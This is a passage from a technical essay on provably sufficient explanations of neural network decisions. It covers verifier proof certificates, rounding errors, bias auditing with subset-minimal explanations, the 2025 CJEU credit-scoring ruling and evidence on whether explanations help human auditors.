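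| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 0.46% | 80.88% | −4.7 |

The explanation comes with the prediction, in well under a thousandth of a second, and ResNet50 is far larger than any network in the verified experiments. But none of these explanations has been proved sufficient. The attack found counterexamples to almost one in five on ImageNet, and it may have missed others. In the same test on MNIST, 97.5% of Anchors explanations survived, whereas the verifier CORA confirmed only 25% in the other 2025 experiment, with changes of just 0.01. The networks differed and CORA is sometimes inconclusive, but a gap this wide suggests that surviving an attack is a much weaker test than verification.

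The MNIST explanations contain about 11 of 784 pixels, perhaps because the training also makes the network robust. Bassan and colleagues note that it resembles adversarial training. If a network is robust, fixing a few pixels is enough to guarantee its prediction within the ball, whatever it uses to recognise the digit. On a small enough network, one verifier query per explanation could check that its pixels are sufficient, as with an Anchors rule.

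### The price in accuracy

Adding interactions improved accuracy less than the abstract's phrase "much higher accuracy" suggests. On California housing, the purely additive model was 86.2% accurate, the one with small groups 87.8% and the one with all pairs 88.9%. On the compas data, the accuracies were 66.5%, 68.0% and 67.4%, in the same order, and on heart disease all three models scored 85.2%. An explanation took 1 to 6 seconds for the purely additive models and 40 to 183 seconds for those with small groups.

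As components grew, explanations soon took too long to compute. On the bike-sharing data, accuracy rose from 91.6% with two features per component to 91.8% with three and 93.0% with four. The average time per explanation rose from 243 seconds with two features to 914 seconds with three. With four, the program explained only 32% of the inputs within an hour each.

Refaeli and colleagues also started from ordinary networks, detected their strongest feature interactions and trained additive models with only those. Each group of interacting features had at most four members, and the program explained every test input. Accuracy fell from 75.3% to 72.7% on diabetes and from 86.9% to 83.6% on heart disease. The additive models made four more errors on 154 diabetes test patients and two more on 61 for heart disease, too few to tell whether they are really worse.

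A proven explanation with a handful of features seems worth a loss of that size for a decision about a loan or a patient. But the proof applies only to the additive model, so a lender would have to use that model to make the decisions. If the lender kept the original network and used the additive model only to explain it, the explanation could be wrong wherever their outputs differ.

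## How far the solver's answer can be trusted

An explanation is only as reliable as the verifier used to compute it, even when it is computed on the model that makes the decisions. Verifiers are complicated programs built for speed, and *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) notes that researchers had seen several of them make errors. Besides ordinary bugs, most verifiers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers to a fixed number of digits. Over a long search, the rounding errors can add up and produce a wrong answer.

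VNN-COMP, the field's yearly competition, runs different verifiers on the same benchmarks, which exposes some of these errors. If one tool returns UNSAT and another finds a real counterexample, the UNSAT answer was wrong. But if every tool misses the counterexample, the error goes undetected. An auditor who wants to be sure of one explanation needs evidence that doesn't depend on trusting any verifier.

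### What a certificate has to contain

Bassan and Katz define a subset-minimal explanation S with one formula, which requires that S is sufficient and that removing any single feature from S allows a counterexample. A certificate has to give evidence for both conditions.

A run on a digit image can produce hundreds of UNSAT answers, but only the last one is needed to show that the explanation is sufficient. The program frees no more features after that answer, so the features fixed in that query are exactly the final explanation. The earlier UNSAT answers concerned larger sets, which by monotonicity are sufficient if the final one is. If one of those answers was wrong, the final set isn't sufficient either, and no correct proof of its sufficiency can exist.

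To show minimality, the certificate needs one counterexample for each kept feature, and the run has already found these. Each one stays valid because the program never fixes new features later. For the loan explanation {1,2}, the certificate consists of a proof that {1,2} is sufficient and the two refused applicants (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0).

| Claim | Evidence | How an outsider checks it |
|---|---|---|
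| S is sufficient | a proof of the last UNSAT answer | run a proof checker |
| feature j can't be removed from S | a counterexample | compare it with v, then run the network on it once |
| feature j stayed because of a timeout | none | nothing to check; S may be longer than necessary |

An average VeriX explanation of an MNIST digit has 181 pixels, so it would come with 181 altered images, one for each pixel, or about 142,000 numbers. An outsider should confirm that each image is within the allowed distance, matches the original on the other 180 pixels of the explanation and gets a different decision. This takes 181 runs of the network, a trivial amount of computation.

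Running the network on the solver's counterexamples would have settled a contradiction in the results of Huang and Marques-Silva on the collision-avoidance networks, where one explanation was empty at radius 0.1 but had two features at radius 0.05. Any counterexample within 0.05 is also within 0.1, so if the network had changed its decision on such a counterexample, the empty explanation would have been wrong.

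The counterexamples in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* don't always pass this check. Its program lets undecided features vary, so a counterexample for one kept feature may also differ from v in other features of the explanation.

### How a solver can prove that nothing exists

A counterexample is always short, but a proof that none exists (an UNSAT answer) may be long. Isac and colleagues point out that if every UNSAT answer had a proof of polynomial length, NP would equal coNP, which would be a major surprise. They record the steps of the verifier's search so that a much simpler program can check them.

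This method works for verifiers based on the simplex algorithm, a standard way of solving linear constraints. The proof is a tree that copies the verifier's case splits, and every branch ends in a set of linear constraints that contradict each other. Farkas' lemma guarantees that we can show each contradiction by multiplying the equations by suitable numbers and adding them up to get an equation that can't hold within the variables' bounds. The proof only has to store these multipliers to record the contradiction in each branch.

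Take the query for {1,2} in the loan network, with x1 = x2 = 1, x3 between 0 and 1, h ≥ 0 and y ≤ 0. Writing t for the neuron's input, the equations are

t − x1 − x2 + 1 = 0

y − h − x3 + 0.5 = 0

These constraints don't yet connect t to h, so they have a solution, for example with x3 = h = 0 and y = −0.5. The solver therefore splits on the neuron, and each case gives a contradiction.

| Case | Facts added | Combination of equations | Largest possible left side |
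|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | t ≤ 0, h = 0 | the first equation alone | 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1 |
| active | t ≥ 0, h − t = 0 | all three added: y − x1 − x2 − x3 + 1.5 = 0 | 0 − 1 − 1 − 0 + 1.5 = −0.5 |

In both cases the left side should equal 0 but can't. The multipliers are 1, 0 for the inactive case and 1, 1, 1 for the active one, and anyone can check them by hand.

In practice, the solver also tightens bounds as it searches. For example, if a neuron's output can't exceed 5, neither can its input. This follows from the shape of the ReLU, so no combination of equations can justify it. The proof stores each such step as a lemma, with the name of the rule applied and the multipliers that establish the bound it starts from (here, the output's limit of 5). The checker accepts only rules from a list agreed in advance. It also confirms that the tree starts from the right query, that each split covers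 both states of a neuron, and that every branch ends in a contradiction. The checker does no division, so rounding errors are less of a problem than in the solver.

### What proofs cost

Isac and colleagues added proof production to Marabou and tested it on 180 queries about the collision-avoidance networks, 113 of which were UNSAT. Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average. The checker rejected the proofs for only 77 of the 1.46 million search-tree leaves, but these were spread over 16 of the 113 queries. cvc5, an SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic, took under 20 seconds per leaf to confirm that all 77 were UNSAT. Marabou's UNSAT answers were therefore correct, although some of its proofs contained numerical errors.

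The team switched off the parts of Marabou that couldn't yet produce proofs, and the 5.7% figure doesn't include the resulting slowdown. Wu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Marabou's proof mode still supported only some of the solver's features.

Proofs also take up a lot of memory, because the solver stores every lemma in case it turns out to matter. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, delete lemmas that no contradiction depends on. They then use the slack in each contradiction. If the left side can reach at most −2 and giving up a lemma raises this to −1, the contradiction survives without the lemma. Dropping the lemmas with the smallest effects first removes the most, for the same reason that freeing the smallest drops first gives the shortest explanation of an additive model. (The printed algorithm also allows a removal that raises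 the limit to exactly 0, which would destroy the contradiction. A proof checker would catch this.)

The table shows the effect on two of their six benchmark groups. The collision-avoidance networks have 300 ReLUs, and the MNIST network has 1,750. Sizes and times are averages over queries that all versions solved, and the last column counts UNSAT queries finished within five hours and 16 GB of memory.

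| Benchmark | Lemmas kept | Multiplier lists per proof | Solving | Checking | UNSAT queries finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | all | 302,021 | 266 s | 66 s | 82 |
| Collision avoidance | only those needed | 52,890 | 295 s | 8 s | 104 |
| MNIST | all | 49,202 | 1,278 s | 1,633 s | 107 |
| MNIST | only those needed | 8,820 | 1,583 s | 266 s | 122 |

On MNIST, checking a proof originally took longer than finding it. Each MNIST query also covers only one rival class, so at these averages a proof against all nine would take about four hours to produce and 40 minutes to check. These were easy cases by the field's standards, since the team included every VNN-COMP benchmark on which the proof-producing version of Marabou scaled reasonably, and none of the networks had more than 1,750 ReLUs.

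Producing a proof for every query in an explanation would be impractical, but only the final set of features needs one, so a program can search with the fastest verifier available and call a proof-producing one at the end. That last query is among the hardest because it has the most free features. If the proof-producing solver times out, a second verifier can recheck the final set with one query per rival class. Agreement between two independently written tools is good evidence that the set is sufficient, but it isn't a proof.

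Many of the fastest methods can't yet produce such proofs. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues leave support for the straight-line bounds used by tools like CROWN to future work, and say it is harder than what they have done because the proof must also justify each line. For reduced networks, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose a two-part proof. The first part shows that the property holds for the reduced network, and the second shows that the reduced network's output ranges contain every output of the original. The scheme is meant to work with any proof-producing verifier and many ways of reducing a network, but they work out the details for only one combination, in which CORA reduces the network and Marabou proves the first part. They call the scheme work in progress and haven't yet measured its overhead.

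### Who checks the checker

If a verifier produces a proof, the user has to trust the proof checker instead of the verifier. The checker is a much smaller program, but it can also have errors. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), Marabou's built-in checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic. It therefore still has a milder form of the weakness that proofs were meant to remove.

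In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) rewrote the checking algorithm in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. This let them prove properties of the checker itself, including the version of Farkas' lemma it relies on. In late 2025, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues still planned to extend it to check the proofs of bound-tightening lemmas.

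Two preprints from December 2025 avoid rounding by storing the multipliers as exact fractions. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* proves that the time to check one contradiction grows linearly with the number of nonzero coefficients in the constraints and the length of the fractions. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* describes a format in which each step of the solver's reasoning produces a small certificate, so the solver can be any program, even an unreliable one. This seems the right design for explanations, since the person who must accept one rarely has reason to trust the solver. Finding the proofs would still require a fast enough solver.

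### From the proof to the network in use

Even a correct proof covers only the query it starts from. Marabou simplifies a query before the search begins, and in the 2022 version the proof started after this step, so checking the proof would not catch an error in the simplification. The query itself may also be wrong. For example, if the original input breaks one of the input rules, the proof can be vacuous, and a proof checker would still accept it. Anyone checking the result should therefore read the input ranges and rules as well.

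The proof also assumes exact real-number arithmetic, but the computer running the network rounds. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues say that verifiers currently assume an ideal mathematical network, and that modelling specific implementations remains a challenge for the whole field.

The loan network shows how rounding can break a guarantee. Suppose x2 ranges from 0.00000001 to 1, and we explain the approval of (1, 1, 0.5). With x1 and x3 fixed, y equals x2, which is always above 0, so {1,3} is provably sufficient. But a program using 32-bit floating-point numbers rounds 1 + 0.00000001 to 1. For the applicant (1, 0.00000001, 0.5), it computes h = 0 and y = 0 and refuses the loan.

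We can guard against this by requiring a margin. If the verifier searches for inputs with y ≤ 0.001 instead of y ≤ 0, an UNSAT answer still holds when rounding changes y by less than 0.001. The verifier would then reject {1,3}. We still have to work out how large the rounding errors can get, and the margin may make some explanations longer.

Rounding can affect counterexamples too, since a solver often returns a point exactly on the boundary. When changes of up to 0.75 are allowed, the refused applicant (0.25, 1, 0.25) has y = 0, so the slightest upward error would turn the refusal into an approval. It is therefore better to run counterexamples on the software that makes the decisions than on the verifier's copy of the network. If a counterexample doesn't change the decision there, the explanation is still sufficient, but the feature kept because of that counterexample may be unnecessary.

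The deployed model can also differ from the verified one in bigger ways, which are easier to introduce and harder to bound. A company might store the weights with fewer digits to save memory, retrain the network on new data, or change how its software scales an applicant's income to a number between 0 and 1. The scaling happens before the network's first layer, so the proof doesn't cover it. A certificate should identify the exact weights and scaling it assumes, so that an outsider can compare them with those in use on the day of the decision.

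## Whether sufficient explanations help an auditor

A correct proof about the right network is useful only if it answers a question someone has. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes auditors as checking whether a model's behaviour and errors comply with the law, and loan applicants as wanting to know how to appeal. An auditor may therefore ask whether a decision depended on a forbidden feature, whether it is wrong, or whether the person affected can contest it. Sufficient explanations help a lot with questions about forbidden features, less with contesting a decision, and only indirectly with finding mistakes.

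### Decisions that depend on a protected feature

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, define protected features as those a classifier should not use, such as gender, ethnicity or zip code. They call a decision biased if changing only protected features can alter it, and prove that a decision is biased exactly when every subset-minimal explanation of it contains at least one protected feature.

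The proof is short. An explanation without protected features guarantees the decision whatever values those features take, so the decision isn't biased. Conversely, if the decision isn't biased, the unprotected features are together sufficient, and removing the unneeded ones leaves a subset-minimal explanation without protected features. Darwiche and Hirth state the result for yes-or-no features, but the argument needs only the fact that a sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added, which also holds for neural networks.

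In one example, a college admits applicants who have good grades and meet at least one of three other conditions, which are passing the entrance exam, being male and coming from a rich hometown. Bob has good grades, failed the exam, is male and comes from a rich hometown. His admission has two explanations, grades with gender and grades with hometown. Each contains a protected feature, so the decision is biased, although no protected feature appears in both. An auditor who changed only Bob's gender, or only his hometown, would see no effect, because the college would reject him only if both changed.

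An auditor can find this out without listing the explanations. La Malfa and colleagues' single query for protected words also works here, because it lets all the protected features vary at once.

Suppose that x3 in the loan network records the branch office and is protected. The approval of (1, 1, 1) has the explanations {1,2} and {3}. The first omits the branch office, so this decision is not biased. Darwiche and Hirth prove that a classifier makes a biased decision on some input exactly when some decision has a subset-minimal explanation containing a protected feature. Because {3} is such an explanation, the network makes a biased decision on some other input.

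Feature 3 can't be dropped from {3}, so the network refuses some applicant with a different x3, for example (0, 0, 0). If we change only that applicant's x3 to 1, {3} guarantees approval. The network therefore refuses (0, 0, 0) and approves (0, 0, 1), although the two applicants differ only in their branch office.

*On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI* (2021) goes further and derives a formula for all the inputs on which a classifier makes a biased decision. We can do this by hand for the loan network. Setting x3 to 1 turns any refusal into an approval, so every refusal is biased. Setting x3 to 0 gives y = h − 0.5, so an approval is biased when h is at most 0.5, or equivalently when x1 + x2 is at most 1.5. If the features vary independently and uniformly, seven in eight decisions are biased.

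### When the audited party picks the explanation

A lender who wanted to hide this could show the auditor the applicant (1, 1, 1) with the explanation {1,2}. The proof would correctly establish that this person's approval did not depend on the branch, but the auditor would learn nothing from it about the other seven decisions in eight.

The order in which the program tries to free features can by itself determine whether an explanation includes a protected feature. If the program tries the protected features first, the explanation contains one only if the decision is biased. If it tries them last, they tend to stay in the explanation, which can reveal that the network is biased even when the decision being explained is not. An auditor should ask for explanations computed in both orders.

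Who picks the applicants matters even more. Every refusal by the loan network is biased, so every explanation of a refusal contains feature 3, the branch office. For example, the refusal of (0, 0, 0) has the explanations {1,3} and {2,3}. An auditor who picks any refused applicant will see the branch office, whichever explanation the lender chooses.

Asking for all the explanations is not always practical, because a decision can have exponentially many. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) makes this point and recommends the "complete reason", which joins them all with "or". For (1, 1, 1), this is "x3 = 1, or x1 = 1 and x2 = 1", so the lender can't choose among explanations. Darwiche and Hirth compute it in time proportional to the size of the classifier's decision diagram, however many explanations there are. But a program has to build that diagram first, and this step limited Shih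 and colleagues to small classifiers with discrete features.

The bias criterion can mislead in other ways. If a verifier timed out, a protected feature may be in the explanation without being necessary, so the auditor should ask for the counterexample that kept it there. Rules about possible inputs can also hide a bias. With the rule x3 ≥ x1, the explanation {1} seems to show that the approval of (1, 0, 1) was unbiased, although the network would refuse this applicant if x3 were 0. Finally, the criterion covers only the network's inputs. If a lender deletes ethnicity from the data but keeps the zip code, no explanation will mention ethnicity, so the auditor has to know to treat the zip code as protected too.

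### How many questions an auditor has to ask

Auditors often can't see the model. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies an auditor who sends inputs to a company and gets back a decision and an explanation for each. The auditor must find out whether two inputs that differ only in one chosen feature can get different decisions. If that feature is the only protected one, this is the same as asking whether the classifier is biased.

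Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs of inputs. If 1% of all such pairs get different decisions, testing about 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

One question is enough to show which features a linear classifier uses if the explanation is the nearest input with a different decision. That input changes each feature in proportion to its weight. If the weights of three features are 2, 1 and 0, it changes the first feature twice as much as the second and leaves the third alone. The counterexamples that VeriX saves don't show which features matter in this way, because a verifier may also change free features that have no effect.

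Anchors can be much less useful. Yadav and colleagues assume anchors with perfect precision, so that all the points an anchor covers get the same decision, much like a sufficient explanation with ranges. In the worst case, the auditor needs about as many queries with these anchors as without explanations. For example, if a linear classifier has no constant term, multiplying an input by a positive number never changes its decision, so an anchor that covers only such multiples gives the auditor no information beyond the decision itself.

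Typical anchors did better in the experiments. The auditor drew up to 30 points from a box around each input and used them as additional labelled examples. On the census income data, the auditor then estimated the classifier's weights with lower error and less than half as many queries. The boxes all had a fixed volume chosen for the experiment, and a company with something to hide would have no reason to supply such helpful ones.

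Yadav and colleagues also tested decision trees, where the explanation is the path the input takes through the tree. The table shows the average number of queries for two of their three datasets.

| Dataset, tree depth | Nodes in tree | Queries with paths | Queries with random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| census income, 9 | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| census income, 15 | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| credit default, 9 | 234 | 17 | 176 |
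| credit default, 15 | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

Their auditor reports a feature as soon as it appears on a path. This can cause false alarms, because a tree may check a feature even when both branches lead to the same decision. A subset-minimal explanation would avoid this error, because by Darwiche and Hirth's theorem every feature in such an explanation affects the decision for some input. Nobody seems to have measured how many queries these explanations would save an auditor of neural networks.

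All of this assumes that the company is honest. If it answers from a different model, Yadav and colleagues see no way for the auditor to notice, and they suggest giving the model to a trusted third party. If only the anchors are false, the auditor can check their precision by sampling. But detecting an error of one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 samples by their formula, far more than the 300 random pairs with which the auditor would have found the bias without any explanation. They conclude that an auditor who expects lies should not use anchors.

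A proof certificate would make the sampling unnecessary, but the auditor would need the network to check it, and the company in this setting keeps the network secret. Yadav and colleagues point to zero-knowledge proofs as a way to allow audits while preserving confidentiality. This cryptographic technique lets someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it.

### Decisions that are wrong

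The length of an explanation may be a warning sign that a decision is wrong, although an explanation doesn't prove whether the decision is correct. Wu and colleagues used VeriX+ to explain handwritten digits that a network had classified correctly and digits it had misclassified. They also explained "attacked" images, which they had altered slightly to fool a different network, and repeated the experiment on a network trained to resist such attacks. The table gives the average number of pixels per explanation, excluding images whose explanation was empty.

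| Images | Ordinary network, correct | Ordinary network, misread | Resistant network, correct | Resistant network, misread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 177 | 399 | 128 | 311 |
| attacked | 466 | 562 | 299 | 536 |

Explanations of misread images were longer than those of correctly read images in every comparison, probably because a network usually has a small margin on images it misreads, so freeing fewer pixels can change its decision.

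The network's confidence reflects the same margin and takes one run of the network to compute, whereas a VeriX+ explanation of a digit takes about half a minute. Wu and colleagues tested explanation length and confidence as signs of a mistake on 1,000 images from each of two collections, where the network had misread half of the images. They call length "competitive" with confidence. A simple classifier that used both correctly identified whether the network had misread the image for 82% of the digits and 73% of the traffic signs.

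In use, such a warning would be much less reliable than 82% suggests. The digit networks misread only 4% to 6% of ordinary test images, not half of them. If the classifier is equally accurate on correct and misread images, only about 15% to 23% of the digits it flags would actually be misread. The warnings may still help an auditor decide which cases to look at first.

The results were better for images of kinds the network had never seen. Wu and colleagues gave a digit-recognition network 300 digits, 300 photographs and 300 traffic signs, all greyscale. They scored each measure by the chance that a random photograph or traffic sign looks more suspicious than a random digit. Explanation length scored 93% for photographs and 98% for traffic signs, better than confidence on both. But photographs are easy to tell from digits, and they did not compare explanation length with a detector trained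 for the purpose.

The table also suggests that explanations are longer for unusual inputs in general. Attacked images that the ordinary network classified correctly had longer explanations than the original images it misclassified. An auditor who finds a 466-pixel explanation therefore has a reason to look at the image, but still has to judge the decision by other means.

### Decisions that someone wants to contest

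In 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on what a person can demand after an automated decision. According to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025), a mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A court found that Dun & Bradstreet Austria had broken EU data protection law by not giving her "meaningful information about the logic involved".

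The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, states that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes the central passage, which entitles the person to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that an authority or court must weigh the competing interests if the company considers part of this information a trade secret.

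The right also applies to companies that only supply a score. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes an earlier case, from 2023, in which the CJEU held that a credit score counts as an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to clear and meaningful explanations of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements.

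A sufficient explanation meets part of this standard well. It is true of the model the company applied, whereas LIME's scores describe a simpler model fitted to that model. On tabular data, it can also be concise. But the customer must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used, and a single explanation can leave out data that mattered, as {1,2} leaves out the branch office. An explanation of one decision also covers only part of the "procedure and principles". The complete reason would come closer to meeting the standard, and the lender could add the network's general rule where it is simple enough to state.

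To see which kind of explanation helps someone contest a decision, take the refused applicant (0, 0, 0).

| Kind | Sets for the refusal | What the applicant learns |
|---|---|---|
| sufficient explanation | {1,3}, {2,3} | with x1 and x3 at 0, no value of x2 leads to approval; the same holds with 1 and 2 swapped |
| contrastive set | {3}, {1,2} | a different branch could have led to approval, and so could higher values of x1 and x2 together |

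The contrastive sets are more useful for an appeal. She can see from the set {3} that she could have been approved at another branch, and if branch is protected, she can base her complaint on that. Marques-Silva also relates contrastive explanations to "actionable recourse", meaning advice on what a person could change to get a different result. The counterexample that comes with the set adds specific values, though the verifier may return ones she could never reach.

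*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) mentions a common objection to explanations by change, that they may involve features a person can't alter, such as age. The objection is sound if the person wants advice, but if she wants to contest the decision, a contrastive set consisting only of her age may be the best evidence she could get.

The sufficient explanation is useful when the applicant believes that the lender's records are wrong. The explanation {1,3} proves that correcting x2 alone would not have changed the decision, so she should check x1 and x3 for errors. Giving her a contrastive explanation as well takes the lender little extra work, because the one-pass procedure already finds contrastive sets.

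### Whether people judge better with explanations

The argument so far has been about what a careful reader could infer, and there is no direct evidence on whether real auditors would infer it. Wu and colleagues, for example, name usefulness to humans as a topic for future work. The available evidence is about other kinds of explanation.

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), participants used written rules to answer questions about recipes and clinical cases and rated the difficulty from 1 to 5. Each additional line in a rule set raised the rating by about 0.05, and asking what would happen if the input changed raised it by a full point. The second result is another reason to give an applicant the contrastive set, since working it out from a sufficient explanation is the kind of task participants found hard.

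*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 370 studies of people making decisions with help from AI. About half of the studies provided explanations, and the explanations did not significantly improve the decisions. The paper also reanalyses an experiment in which participants had to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that LIME scored as important raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so much of the benefit may not have come from what the highlights revealed about the model.

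Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal decision-maker who already has the input and the model's prediction gains nothing from an explanation, since it is computed from those two. Explanations can then help only people who don't use all the information they have. But the proof takes the model as given, and an auditor is trying to learn about the model. Someone who knows only that the loan network approved (1, 1, 1) can't deduce that it approves everyone with x3 = 1, so the explanation {3} gives even an ideal reasoner new information.

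One of their experiments comes closer to an audit. They trained two language classifiers, one with toxic comments in its training data and one without. A language model, Qwen3-14B, stood in for a human judge and had to tell from an input and an explanation which kind of classifier had produced the explanation. The explanations listed one to five of the classifier's internal features, extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activity into more readable parts. In theory, three features contained nearly all the useful information. The judge's accuracy did not improve with one or two features, and rose by 2 points with three and 4 points with five. Because the judge was not a person and the explanations came with no proof, the result is only a hint that auditors may miss much of what an explanation contains.

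Defenders of provable explanations can accept all of these findings. Marques-Silva argues that explanations without guarantees can lead human decision-makers into error, and that using them in high-risk settings creates distrust. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) argues that sufficient explanations offer guarantees of rigour that other approaches don't. The hotel-review results support this position in one respect, because if random highlights help people almost as much as real ones, we can't use a user study to judge whether an explanation is true.

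The correctness of an explanation matters a great deal when an auditor and a lender distrust each other. If the auditor cites an Anchors rule as the reason for a refusal, the lender may produce a counterexample, and on some credit data nearly every such rule had one. The lender can dispute the relevance of a proven explanation but not its correctness.

The critics reply that a true explanation can still be useless. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work that found that properties such as faithfulness to the model are neither necessary nor sufficient for better human understanding. Chen and colleagues prove that an explanation derived from the model can't help people recognize the model's errors better unless they bring some knowledge of the task. To recognize an error from {3}, for instance, someone has to know already that a branch office is a poor basis for lending.

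Knowledge of the task can also mislead the auditor. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, participants agreed with a prediction more often when its explanation matched their intuitions. If x1 and x2 were income and savings, the explanation {1,2} would look reasonable, and an auditor might approve the network without asking about anyone else. A proof could make this worse, because people may take "provably sufficient" to mean "justified".

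The defenders seem to have the stronger case on protected features. A verifier can find two applicants who differ only in their branch office but get different decisions, and the auditor can see what is wrong without interpreting an explanation. But the critics are right that a proof doesn't replace knowledge of the subject when the auditor is looking for mistakes.

A controlled study could test how much of the theoretical benefit real auditors get in practice. Researchers could train some networks to depend on a branch office and others not to. They could then give groups of professional auditors plain decisions, sufficient explanations or contrastive sets, and count how many of the biased networks each group finds. For another group, the lender could choose which explanations to show.
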